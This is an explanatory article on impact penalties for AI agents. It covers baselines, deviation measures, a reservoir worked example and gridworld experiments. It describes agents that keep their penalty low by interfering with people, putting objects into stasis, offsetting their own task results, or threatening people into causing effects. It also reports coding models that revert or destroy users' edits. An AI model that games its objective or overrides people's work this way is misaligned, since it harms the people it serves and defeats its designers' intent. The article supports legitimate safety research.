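# Impact Penalties and Agents That Hold Measured Variables Fixed

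## What an impact penalty is and how an agent can keep it low

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The reward describes the task, and the penalty discourages the agent from changing other things that it should leave alone but that nobody wrote down. Researchers in AI safety have worked on such penalties since the mid-2010s, also under the names "impact measure", "impact regularizer" and "low-impact AI".

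Impact penalties are easy to describe but have proved hard to get right. The agent responds to a number calculated from a set of measurements, not to impact itself, and some ways of keeping that number low involve interfering a great deal with the agent's surroundings.

### Why penalise change in general

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses a scene from the film *Fantasia* to explain the need for an impact penalty. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps fetching pails long after the cauldron overflows. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, treats the broom as a program that looks through the available actions and takes one with a high expected score. The score looks harmless because the broom gets credit for a full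 cauldron and nothing extra per pail. But the program maximises the expected score, and it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. If it is 99.9% sure and has resources to spare, another pail raises the probability slightly, because the cauldron may leak or "full" may mean a little above the brim. Nothing in the score counts against the extra pail, because Mickey didn't include the state of the floor.

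Adding the floor to the agent's objective would still leave out other things the agent could damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. The designers can penalize breaking the vase, but they can hardly add a penalty for every socket the robot might short and every wall it might damage. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) adds that the list has to grow with the power of the AI. An AI could satisfy an instruction to filter spam by shutting down the internet, or an instruction to cure a patient's cancer by killing the patient. Each added rule excludes one such method but leaves others, and a more capable AI can carry out more of them.

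A penalty on change as such would make the list unnecessary. The assumption is that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so an arbitrary change is more likely to make things worse than better. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, connect this with the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify what stays the same when something happens. A designer can usually say what the task should change but has much more trouble saying what it should not. Amodei and colleagues also point out that side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot paints or cleans, so one good penalty might work for many tasks.

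In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) explain the hope behind impact penalties with a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and do nothing else. An impact penalty is an attempt to specify "do nothing else" without first specifying everything that humans value.

In some cases, an impact penalty can discourage beneficial side effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing another job; the penalty would discourage it from doing so. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding side effects is a measurable proxy for what designers care about, which is avoiding harm to other people's interests.

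### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein, philosophers at Oxford when they wrote the paper, give the agent this quantity to maximise:

U = u − μR

Here u is an ordinary utility function, a number that rises as the agent does its task better. R is the penalty function, which rises with the agent's impact. The scaling factor μ (mu) sets how many units of u it takes to offset one unit of R.

An agent with an impact penalty maximizes u − μR, where u scores its task, R measures its impact, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty requires u to have a ceiling that the agent can come close to without much difficulty, while R has no ceiling. If u were one point per paperclip, without limit, enough paperclips would outweigh even the penalty for covering a continent with factories. Now cap u at 1, and let an agent that does nothing score 0 on both u and R. Any plan for which μR exceeds 1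 is then worse than doing nothing, because no plan can score more than 1 on u. Similarly, once a broom filling a cauldron is 99.9% certain that the cauldron is full, more pails can add at most 0.001 to u, so a penalty of 0.002 for a wet floor is enough to stop it. The cap doesn't stop a drastic plan that leaves R near zero, so R must be large whenever the impact is large.

The scale μ should make the penalty large enough to deter needless side effects but small enough to allow necessary ones. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argue that the penalty should outweigh the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase, but not the value of an omelette, which can't be made without breaking eggs. Lindner and colleagues note that μ also converts units, since the deviation may be measured in centimetres or broken vases and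 the reward is not.

The natural way to choose μ is to start with a value so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because the agent could still do nothing after a million reductions, and the next one could skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. They also suspect that some tasks have no useful range, because people would report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, and this would change the world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the problem of choosing μ by recalibrating the scale as the agent runs instead of fixing it in advance, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

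Even a well-chosen penalty tends to reduce harm partly by making an agent do less. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which studies language-model agents that do one another favours, a penalty on favours that harm an absent team cut the rate of harm among the experiment's "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. That penalty covered one kind of harm, which the experimenters had named in advance. A penalty on change in general applies to far more of what an agent does, so it would probably suppress more activity.

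### Tracked variables, baseline and deviation measure

The formula leaves R almost undefined. Krakovna and colleagues define it using a baseline, which is the state to compare the actual state with, and a deviation measure, which turns the difference into a number. At each time step their agent receives r − β·d(s, s′), where r is the task reward, s the actual state, s′ the baseline state, d the deviation measure and β the scale that Armstrong and Levinstein call μ. Lindner and colleagues find that this form covers most proposals in the literature. The designer must also choose which features of the world count as the state.

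Those features are the tracked variables, and everything else is untracked. Naiff and Goel write them as a list of functions, each of which takes a state of the world and returns one number. Some selection is unavoidable because every action moves atoms and the displacement spreads, so a penalty on atoms would treat every action as having an enormous impact. Armstrong and Levinstein would choose broad quantities, possibly billions of them. They would leave out the AI's own electricity consumption, which differs as soon as the machine is on, but might include the consumption of a much larger area, where the machine's share is negligible. Even a choice of description that seems harmless can affect the penalty. Amodei and colleagues mention a spinning fan, which is a constant feature of the room under one description of the state and a source of endless change under another.

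For software agents, the selection can take the form of a contract. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme for pricing the risk of such agents' actions. Under this scheme, an action has side effects if it alters at least one designated external component, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot quickly and freely reverse the change by itself. The designated components include financial ledgers, persistent databases, messages to third parties and security permissions, while the agent's internal reasoning is exempt.

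The baseline needs a definition of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues assume a null action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step. With it, the usual baselines are these:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent taken the null action at every step from the start.
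- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent taken the null action instead of its latest action, with everything it did earlier left standing.
- The "never switched on" baseline, which Armstrong and Levinstein use, is the world as it would be had nobody turned the agent on.

Lindner and colleagues observe that an idle agent can affect the world differently from an agent that was never turned on, because a running system may influence its environment just by being there. In Armstrong and Levinstein's setup, a signal travels down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it, and the AI starts only if the signal arrives. The penalty, R, measures how far the probabilities of future worlds given that the signal arrives (X) differ from their probabilities given that it doesn't (not-X). Armstrong and Levinstein would also seal the AI in a box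 so that nobody outside can see whether it is running and only its decisions can make a visible difference.

Later work has mostly preferred the versions with a null action, which are easier to simulate. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, uses the stepwise inaction baseline because it penalizes each effect only once and does not penalize inaction. To account for delayed effects, designers using this baseline also have to simulate what follows the action and what follows the null action, with the agent idle afterward in both cases, and compare the two over time.

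Doing nothing can cause harm, which is a problem for every baseline that relies on inaction. A car on a highway crashes if it takes the null action, as Lindner and colleagues point out, and a robot that stops acting while carrying a heavy box drops it. Amodei and colleagues suggest using a known safe policy as the baseline instead, though someone has to design that policy for each task. The right baseline can also change over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures an AI adviser's influence against what the human would do without the adviser, and acknowledges that a person's unaided skill declines with disuse, so a comparison fixed on day one becomes less appropriate.

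The remaining choice is how to measure deviation from the baseline. With one tracked variable, the simplest measure is the absolute difference between its actual and baseline values. With many, designers have to combine the differences. A sum lets many trivial changes add up to a large penalty. A maximum, which Armstrong and Levinstein use for probabilities and Naiff and Goel for features, has the opposite fault, because once one variable is far from its baseline, the agent can move all the others just as far without increasing the penalty. Designers can also penalize only decreases, so that increases add nothing to the penalty.

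Some measures ignore how large a change is. *Individual Disempowerment* uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, and acknowledges that a small displacement and a catastrophic one can produce the same distance. Other measures compare the options that remain open to the agent instead of the variables' values.

### A reservoir in a drought

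For example, an agent manages a reservoir whose water level is 100 cm. A drought will lower the level by 6 cm. Watering a field earns the agent 10 points and lowers the level by 4 cm. The agent can also import water from a neighbouring valley, losing 0.1 point for each centimetre added. At the end, it loses a penalty of 1 point for each centimetre of difference between the reservoir's level and the baseline level.

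In Armstrong and Levinstein's notation, u is the 10 points for watering minus the points lost for any imports, R is the gap in centimetres and μ is 1. The task can earn at most 10 points, while draining the reservoir would lose the agent over 90. The reservoir's level is the only tracked variable, so the field, the valley next door and the people in both are untracked. The deviation measure is the absolute difference, so a level 3 cm too high is penalized as much as a level 3 cm too low. Krakovna and colleagues penalize their agents at every time step, but this example applies a single penalty at the end to keep the arithmetic short. The designers still have to pick a baseline, and the agent's highest-scoring option depends on which one they pick.

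### Five ways to a low penalty

An agent can keep its penalty low by doing little, which is what the designers intended, as long as the agent remains useful. It can also prevent changes that it did not cause, which researchers call interference or clinginess. For example, a simulated agent of Krakovna and colleagues took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a diner could eat it. An agent can also counteract its own earlier effects to return to the baseline, which is called offsetting. Another of their agents rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break. An agent can also gain control over people or its surroundings to make them follow the baseline course, and a penalty that makes this worthwhile creates a stasis incentive. Finally, an agent can make changes of any size to things that the tracked variables don't measure.

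## Preventing changes the agent did not cause

An agent with a starting-state baseline has the most direct reason to interfere, that is, to prevent changes it did not cause. Rivers fall, people eat and other machines keep working, so the world moves away from its starting state even if the agent does nothing. The penalty for a change is the same whatever caused it, and the agent can avoid the penalty by preventing the change.

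In 2016, Amodei and colleagues called a penalty on the distance between the present state and an initial state "very naive", because an agent with such a penalty would resist changes from any other source, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. They suggested comparing the world with what it would have been under a very passive policy, which is the idea behind the inaction baseline. A change that would have happened anyway then appears on both sides of the comparison and adds nothing to the penalty.

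The two baselines differ only where something besides the agent changes the world. In a room where nothing moves by itself, an hour of inaction leaves everything as it was at the start, so a starting-state baseline does no harm.

### Cancelling the drought

In the reservoir example, the starting-state baseline is 100 cm, the level before the drought. The agent's main options score as follows:

| Plan | Final level | Task points | Import cost | Penalty | Score |
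|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 94 cm | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Water the field | 90 cm | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Water and import 4 cm | 94 cm | 10 | 0.4 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Water and import 10 cm | 100 cm | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The agent's highest-scoring plan is to water the field and import 10 cm of water. Four of those centimetres replace the water that went to the field. The other six make up for the drought. Importing those six lowers the agent's score by 0.6 points but avoids a loss of 6 points.

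Importing 6 cm would be worthwhile even if nobody had asked the agent to water anything, because it would score −0.6 by importing and −6 by doing nothing. This undermines the argument for capping the task reward, which assumed that an idle agent scores 0. With a starting-state baseline in a changing world, the agent is penalized for doing nothing and may have to act to avoid the penalty.

Changing the scale of the penalty doesn't help much either. The agent loses 0.1 point for each centimetre of water it imports and avoids a penalty of μ points, so it offsets the drought whenever μ is above 0.1. Raising μ to make the agent more cautious gives it a stronger reason to interfere. If designers lower μ below 0.1, the agent leaves the drought alone, but the penalty for emptying the entire reservoir is then less than the 10 points for watering one field.

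Some people would welcome a full reservoir in a drought, but the scores would be the same if a town had drawn the 6 cm for drinking water, so the agent would have the same reason to reverse the loss. If closing the town's valve would lose the agent less than 0.6 points, it would score higher by doing that than by importing water. With an inaction baseline of 94 cm, the agent has no reason to reverse the loss. Importing the 6 cm would deduct 0.6 points and add a 6-point penalty, because the reservoir would be fuller than it would have been without the agent.

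### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, that represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a diner eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. It can go left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or step into the dish's square, which knocks the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, and there is no penalty for moving.

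The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each state and corrects the estimates as it gains experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It chose actions at random at first, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. A perfect simulator of the environment supplied the results of the null action. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight scales from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and used the same procedure in their other gridworlds.

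"Performance" here is a separate score that reflects what the designers want and that the agent never observes. The researchers scaled it so that 1 stands for the best behaviour and 0 for the undesired behaviour, which in this environment is taking the sushi off the belt. They compared three deviation measures:

- Relative reachability measures how many states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline state.
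- Attainable utility measures how much the agent's ability to earn other rewards has changed.
- Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state itself.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so it left the dish alone most of the time. With the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, all three measures gave near-optimal performance. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility agents both scored 0, worse than the agent with no penalty, because they took the sushi away from the diner.

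The agent's penalty increases when the diner eats the sushi because eating is irreversible. After the meal, the agent can never again reach any state in which the dish is intact, although it could reach all those states at the start. Taking the dish off the belt keeps many of them available. The agent has no interest in the sushi or the diner, but it is penalized for losing options.

Choosing a better scale would probably not have helped. The researchers picked the best-performing of eight scales and still got 0, so none of the eight can have prevented the interference. Both routes earn 50 points in the same number of steps, so even a tiny penalty determines which one the agent takes. If the agent had to go out of its way to reach the dish, a low scale might have prevented it from interfering with the diner, just as a μ below 0.1 prevents interference with the drought. Krakovna and colleagues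 designed the environment to bring out this one behaviour, and they describe their gridworlds as a proof of concept.

The unreachability penalty did not produce interference even with the starting-state baseline. In this environment, the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 throughout. Because the penalty is the same for every action, the agent behaves as if it had none. Unreachability is still not a safe measure. If the agent could have kept the starting state within reach by taking the dish, it would have had a reason to take it. The measure also causes other problems because it does not depend on how much damage the agent does.

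Krakovna and colleagues expect the same behaviour from other methods that use the starting state as a reference. Some methods for safe exploration require an agent to keep its starting point reachable while it learns. A 2019 method by Shah and colleagues infers what people want from the state of the world when the agent arrives, on the assumption that people have already arranged it to suit them. That assumption is also the usual argument for penalizing change. It may well be true of the restaurant when the agent arrives, but people still want some things there to change, such as the dish on the belt, which is there for somebody to eat.

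### Whitelisting

In 2018, Alex Turner, who later worked on the attainable utility measure, took a different approach that he called whitelisting. Writing as TurnTrout in *Worrying about the Vase*, he proposed listing the changes an agent may make and penalizing all others.

The agent divides what it observes into objects and estimates the probabilities of what each object is, such as 98% for a vase and 2% for a heap of shards. A supervisor shows it examples of acceptable changes, which make up the whitelist. If an action shifts probability from one class to another and the whitelist doesn't include that change, the agent loses points in proportion to the size of the shift. Each entry works in one direction, so the designers can allow an agent to mend vases without allowing it to break them, whereas a simple measure of distance penalizes both equally. In a variant, the agent represents objects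 as points in a learned space, and its penalty depends on how far a change is from the nearest permitted one.

TurnTrout compared an ordinary Q-learning agent with a whitelisting agent in 100 randomly generated gridworlds. Both earned reward for reaching a goal quickly, and neither had an explicit penalty for breaking things. The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. The whitelisting agent, with a reasonable level of simulated sensor noise, finished every world without side effects. This shows that a short list of permitted changes can replace a long list of forbidden ones, at least in small worlds with a few kinds of objects. It doesn't show how the agent would treat a person who was about to break a vase.

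A whitelist records which changes are acceptable but not who makes them, so the agent has the same reason to prevent a vase from breaking whether it or somebody else would be responsible. TurnTrout expected the agent to treat that person badly. He introduced the word "clingy" for an agent that "not only stops itself from having certain effects, but also stops you", and wrote that whitelisting agents were clingy. If the penalty is large compared with the task reward, the easiest plan may be to put every vulnerable object into protective stasis before doing the task. The designers could instead allow each kind of change as many times as it would have happened without the agent. That would bring back the inaction baseline and the question of which events the agent should be held responsible for.

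### Who answers for a broken vase

In a post two weeks later, TurnTrout used a forest fire to explore this question. Someone can start a fire directly, persuade another person to start it, provoke that person unintentionally, or set off a long chain of events that leads the other person to light a match. People hold someone much more responsible in the first case than in the last. But if someone could foresee every consequence of their actions, the cases would be alike, because in each one the fire happens if they act and doesn't happen if they don't.

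An agent with an inaction baseline is penalized for everything that would not have happened without it, including what other people choose to do in response to its actions. The better it can predict people, the more of their behaviour it can connect to its penalty, and the more reason it has to control them.

Suppose a person will break a vase whether or not the agent is there. An agent with a starting-state baseline gains by stopping them. An agent with an inaction baseline does not, because the vase is broken in the baseline too. Now suppose the agent moves the vase within the person's reach as part of its task, and the person decides to smash it. The vase would have stayed intact without the agent, so the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for the person's decision, and the agent now gains by stopping them.

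TurnTrout proposed penalizing the agent only for its own effects. At each step, the agent simulates the future with and without its next action and identifies the effects that occur only if it acts. It is penalized for one of these effects only if the effect then really happens at the predicted time step. He added this condition because an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it would otherwise be penalized for a breakage that never occurs. The calculation is a form of the stepwise inaction baseline. It relies on the strong assumptions that the agent can predict other people perfectly and identify everyone in its surroundings who makes choices.

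By TurnTrout's account, this removes the agent's reason to stop other people, since their effects no longer add to its penalty. But it also gives the agent a reason to use them. If the agent wants the vase gone, it can threaten the person until they smash it, and pay nothing. It could also manipulate them more directly if it had the means. He later called this scapegoating. The outcomes depend on how the designers calculate the penalty:

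| What happens | All change since the start counts | Differences from inaction count | Only the agent's own effects count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person breaks the vase and would have done so anyway | The agent gains by stopping them | No penalty | No penalty |
| A person breaks the vase after the agent moved it within reach | The agent gains by stopping them | The agent gains by stopping them | No penalty |
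| A person breaks the vase because the agent threatened them | The agent pays | The agent pays | No penalty, so threats are worthwhile |

Most people can tell the difference between forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint and doing something after which they choose to break it. TurnTrout could not find a way to state that difference without deciding which kinds of influence over people are acceptable. This is a serious problem for impact penalties, because designers turned to them to avoid specifying human values in that kind of detail. In a later post, TurnTrout argued that any penalty based on the state of the world forces a choice between clinginess and scapegoating, and that this choice requires value judgements. He also listed avoiding both as a requirement for a good impact measure, though he no longer endorses grading measures by that list.

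The dilemma may be less strict than it appears in the table. Locking people up so that they can't break vases is also a large change that the agent causes. An agent penalized for people's reactions might therefore incur a smaller penalty by not influencing them in the first place, which is roughly what designers would want. This depends on which variables are tracked. If they include the condition of vases but not whether people can move about freely, locking people up adds nothing to the penalty.

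### Coding agents and other people's edits

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a software agent an impact penalty and recorded whether it blocked other users' changes. The nearest evidence comes from coding agents, language models that edit a software project on a user's behalf. People often edit the same project in the meantime. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59% of the real coding sessions they analysed. If such an agent lost points for every line that differed from the project's starting state, it would score higher by undoing the user's edits.

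Coding agents sometimes undo users' changes even without an impact penalty. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, meaning actions that delete or corrupt data, when they encountered edits a user had made while the model was working. OpenAI trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it did not revert them. On a test of preserving users' changes and avoiding destructive actions, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75. The improvement is modest, and the models differ in other ways, so the training may not account for all of it.

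The tendency has lasted into later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same problem and training, along with a new prompt that tells the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before it continues. OpenAI ran the test again on GPT-5.5, which, according to a blog summary by bayesiansapien (2026), scored 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions but only 0.57 for preserving the user's work and 0.52 for undoing only its own work. If these second-hand figures are right, the model is much better at avoiding obvious destruction than at keeping track of which work is its own and which is the user's. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, which is a broader problem than reverting edits.

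An agent can also overwrite someone's changes by accident. In an experiment in *Aegis OS* (2026), three coding agents started from the same version of a file and wrote to it directly. The last to finish overwrote the others' edits, and only one of the three new features survived. All three survived when each agent worked on a separate copy and the system merged the results. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice changes by moving a clinic session after the agent had looked up its location. Claude Opus 5 completed 0 of 16 bookings correctly when nothing drew its attention to the change, 2 of 16 with a reminder to check the source, and 15 of 16 when it saw the new location. A test for interference would have to rule out such accidents, because an agent working from an outdated copy can undo a change without any incentive to do so.

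In Tan and colleagues' main experiment, undoing the user's change was often the right thing to do. While the agent worked on the relevant code, a simulated user made up to three small, plausible edits that conflicted with the task. Across nine models, the share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Among runs that failed on tasks the model had solved without the edits, 63.3% ended with the user's conflicting code still in place. In a smaller sample, GPT 5.5 removed or replaced the last edit in 90% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 80%. These two models' performance also fell the least. Seven models were also tested with harmless edits and performed almost exactly as well as without edits, so outside changes alone did not disrupt them.

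OpenAI rewarded its model for leaving conflicting edits alone, while the tests in SWE-Touch favour models that remove them. Both are reasonable, because the right response depends on what the user wants, which the agent can't tell from the file changes alone. Tan and colleagues suggest training agents on a mix of helpful, incomplete, ambiguous and conflicting edits, and rewarding them for working out what the user intended and asking when it is unclear.

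## Undoing the agent's own effects to return to the baseline

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cures cancer under an impact penalty that tracks the number of deaths per year, among other variables. The AI then keeps that number where it would have been without the cure, which it can do by killing about as many people as the cure saves.

Offsetting is the agent's reversal of its own effects. The inaction baseline removes the reason to interfere with changes the agent didn't cause, but it doesn't include the agent's own effects, so they still count as deviations. If the agent is penalized at every time step, the penalty for those effects continues as long as they last, and the agent can end it by reversing them.

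The effects the agent reverses may be the whole point of the task. Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to how designers write rewards. A reward usually depends on completing the task, such as curing cancer, and leaves out the benefits that make the task worth doing, such as longer lives, because nobody can list them all. Those benefits still differ from the baseline, so the agent loses points for them.

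### Refilling the reservoir

In the reservoir example, the inaction baseline is 94 cm, the level after the drought. The points for watering, importing and deviating are the same as before.

| Plan | Final level | Task points | Import cost | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 94 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water the field | 90 cm | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Water and import 4 cm | 94 cm | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 9.6 |
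| Water and import 10 cm | 100 cm | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

An idle agent scores 0 again, but the best plan is still to import water, this time to replace the 4 cm that went to the field. If the agent waters the field and imports x centimetres, with x between 0 and 4, it scores 6 + 0.9x, so it does best by importing all 4. A larger μ makes refilling more attractive.

Replacing the water leaves the field watered, though it may harm the neighbouring valley. Suppose the agent can also pump the water back out of the field for 0.05 points per centimetre. It waters the field, collects its 10 points, pumps the 4 cm back and scores 9.8. The reservoir ends at 94 cm and the penalty is 0 under both plans, but the second plan leaves the field dry.

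### The vase on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested for this kind of behaviour in another gridworld, using the same training procedure as in the sushi experiment. A conveyor belt carries a vase toward the end of the belt, where it breaks. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses no points for moving. Each episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then stay put, but an offsetting agent puts it back. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98 out of 1.

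Every penalty worked well with the starting-state baseline, in which the vase is intact. With the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks, the results depended on whether the deviation measure was discounted and whether the penalty covered only losses ("truncation") or gains as well. A discounted measure multiplies a state's reachability by 0.99 for each step needed to get there, while an undiscounted one measures only whether the agent can get there at all.

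| Deviation measure | Discounted? | Changes that count | Behaviour with the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Yes | Difficulty of reaching the baseline state | Puts the vase back |
| Unreachability | No | Difficulty of reaching the baseline state | Leaves it off the belt |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Losses only | Puts the vase back |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Gains and losses | Puts the vase back |
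| Relative reachability | No | Losses only | Leaves it off the belt |
| Relative reachability | No | Gains and losses | Puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility | Yes | Losses only | Leaves it off some of the time |
| Attainable utility | Yes | Gains and losses | Puts the vase back |

The agents that reliably left the vase alone had no penalty to offset. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent can still reach every state it could have reached from the baseline, including those with a broken vase. An undiscounted penalty that ignores gains in reachability is therefore 0.

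Breaking the vase takes a few steps, so with discounting, the broken-vase states are slightly harder to reach. If it takes five steps, the discounted unreachability penalty is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. The agent already has its 50 points and loses nothing by moving, so even this small penalty is enough to determine what it does next. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the agent is also penalized for being able to reach states with an intact vase, which it could not reach if the vase had broken. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that the mixed result for attainable utility came from training that had not converged.

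The undiscounted version that counts only losses also has a drawback, because it penalizes only irreversible effects. An agent with this penalty could empty every cupboard onto the floor without penalty, as long as it could put everything back. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that designers need a different baseline if they also want to discourage reversible changes.

### Comparing one action at a time

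The stepwise inaction baseline, which leaves out only the agent's latest action, removes the reason to offset. After the agent is penalized for a change, that change becomes part of the baseline for the next step, so reversing it later would be penalized as a new change.

In the reservoir example, this requires the designers to apply the penalty after each action instead of once at the end. Watering the field lowers the level by 4 cm compared with not watering it, so the agent loses 4 points and scores 6. If it then imports 4 cm, the level is 4 cm higher than if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent loses another 4 points for this, plus 0.4 for the import, and its total falls to 1.6. The agent therefore waters the field and stops. No value of μ makes refilling worthwhile, because a larger μ also raises the penalty for importing water.

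In the vase gridworld, all eight versions of the penalty performed well with this baseline.

When an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase does not break until later, and by then the breakage is part of the baseline. Designers catch such delayed effects with simulations called inaction rollouts. The vase breaks in the rollout that follows the action but not in the one that follows the null action, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

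Turner's original version compares the rollouts at one future time step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues use all future steps. For each rollout, they take a weighted average of the value of its states, with a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ on the state k steps ahead, where γ is a discount factor just below 1. Suppose an intact vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0. If the vase stays intact in one rollout and breaks after two steps in the other, the averages are 1 and 1 − γ², so they differ by γ². With γ at 0.99, the agent receives 98% of the penalty for smashing the vase at once. If the vase takes 100 steps to break, it receives 37%.

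The baseline also depends on what counts as one action. If a single valve both waters the field and refills the reservoir, the agent compares opening it with leaving it shut. The level is 94 cm either way, so the agent scores 9.6 by opening it. An agent that could only water and refill separately would benefit from giving up as much as 3.6 points to get such a valve. Some researchers call this ex ante offsetting, because the agent builds the reversal into the original action. In the cancer example, the equivalent is a cure that also kills each patient on the day the cancer would have.

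### Harms that become part of the baseline

The stepwise baseline depends on a sensible null action. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. A baseline that follows the road would solve this problem, but it is hard to define without tailoring it to the task. If the agent had set off from a parked car, the inaction baseline would be a parked car with a full cup, so the agent would be penalized for the spill. Lindner and colleagues point out that the inaction baseline fails in the same way as the stepwise one when the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

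Another fault in the rollouts is that the simulated agent stops acting after its latest action. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but not the planned landing, so the agent can lose points for a fall that would never happen. They suggest simulating what the agent would do next. Naiff and Goel consider a similar approach, in which the agent chooses a whole plan for a fixed period and compares it with doing nothing for the same period. But within that period the comparison works like the ordinary inaction baseline, so the agent again has a reason to offset its effects. The comparison also still misses effects that appear after the period ends.

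Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that removing every reason for an agent to undo its own effects can cause harm. In their example, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it doesn't close the door behind it, the wind knocks over a vase inside.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the break. The total penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door, because once it is outside, the baseline of doing nothing already includes an open door and a broken vase. With the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent is still at home and the vase is intact, so closing the door avoids the penalty.

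Suppose that the agent earns 10 points for reaching the store, the penalty for the broken vase is 4, and the effort of closing the door takes off 0.1. With the inaction baseline, the agent scores 9.9 if it closes the door and 6 if it leaves it open. With the stepwise baseline, it still scores 6 for leaving the door open, but closing the door brings the score down to 5.9, or to 1.9 if the penalty also covers improvements on the expected outcome. The arithmetic is almost the same as for the reservoir. The inaction baseline rewards closing the door for the same reason that it rewards pumping the field dry.

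Krakovna has also described a more dangerous case, in which a car accelerates along a road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. Once the car is moving, it will run the light if the agent does nothing. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and after that the penalty gives it no reason to brake. If the designers make the penalty large enough to prevent this, the car may never set off.

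### Rewarding the result as long as it lasts

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues change their earlier advice and recommend the inaction baseline, which allows offsetting. They rely on the task reward to protect the results of the task. They argue that it is reasonable to expect designers to describe what they want done, so the reward should cover every state in which the task is complete, not just the moment of completion. In the vase gridworld, the agent would receive 1 point at each step while the vase is intact and nothing otherwise, so it would lose reward by putting the vase back.

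The same change works for the reservoir. If the 10 points depend on the field being wet at the end, pumping the water back out scores −0.2, while importing 4 cm still scores 9.6.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections. The most serious one is about the size of the reward, which must outweigh the penalty for the results the designers want to keep. A completed task can also have harmful effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may be large enough for the agent to ignore them. In the cancer example, the reward would have to outweigh the penalty for a huge change in the number of deaths. The agent could then make other changes that the penalty rates as equally large and still come out ahead. This weakens the argument for capping the task reward, which was that the reward could then never make up for a drastic change.

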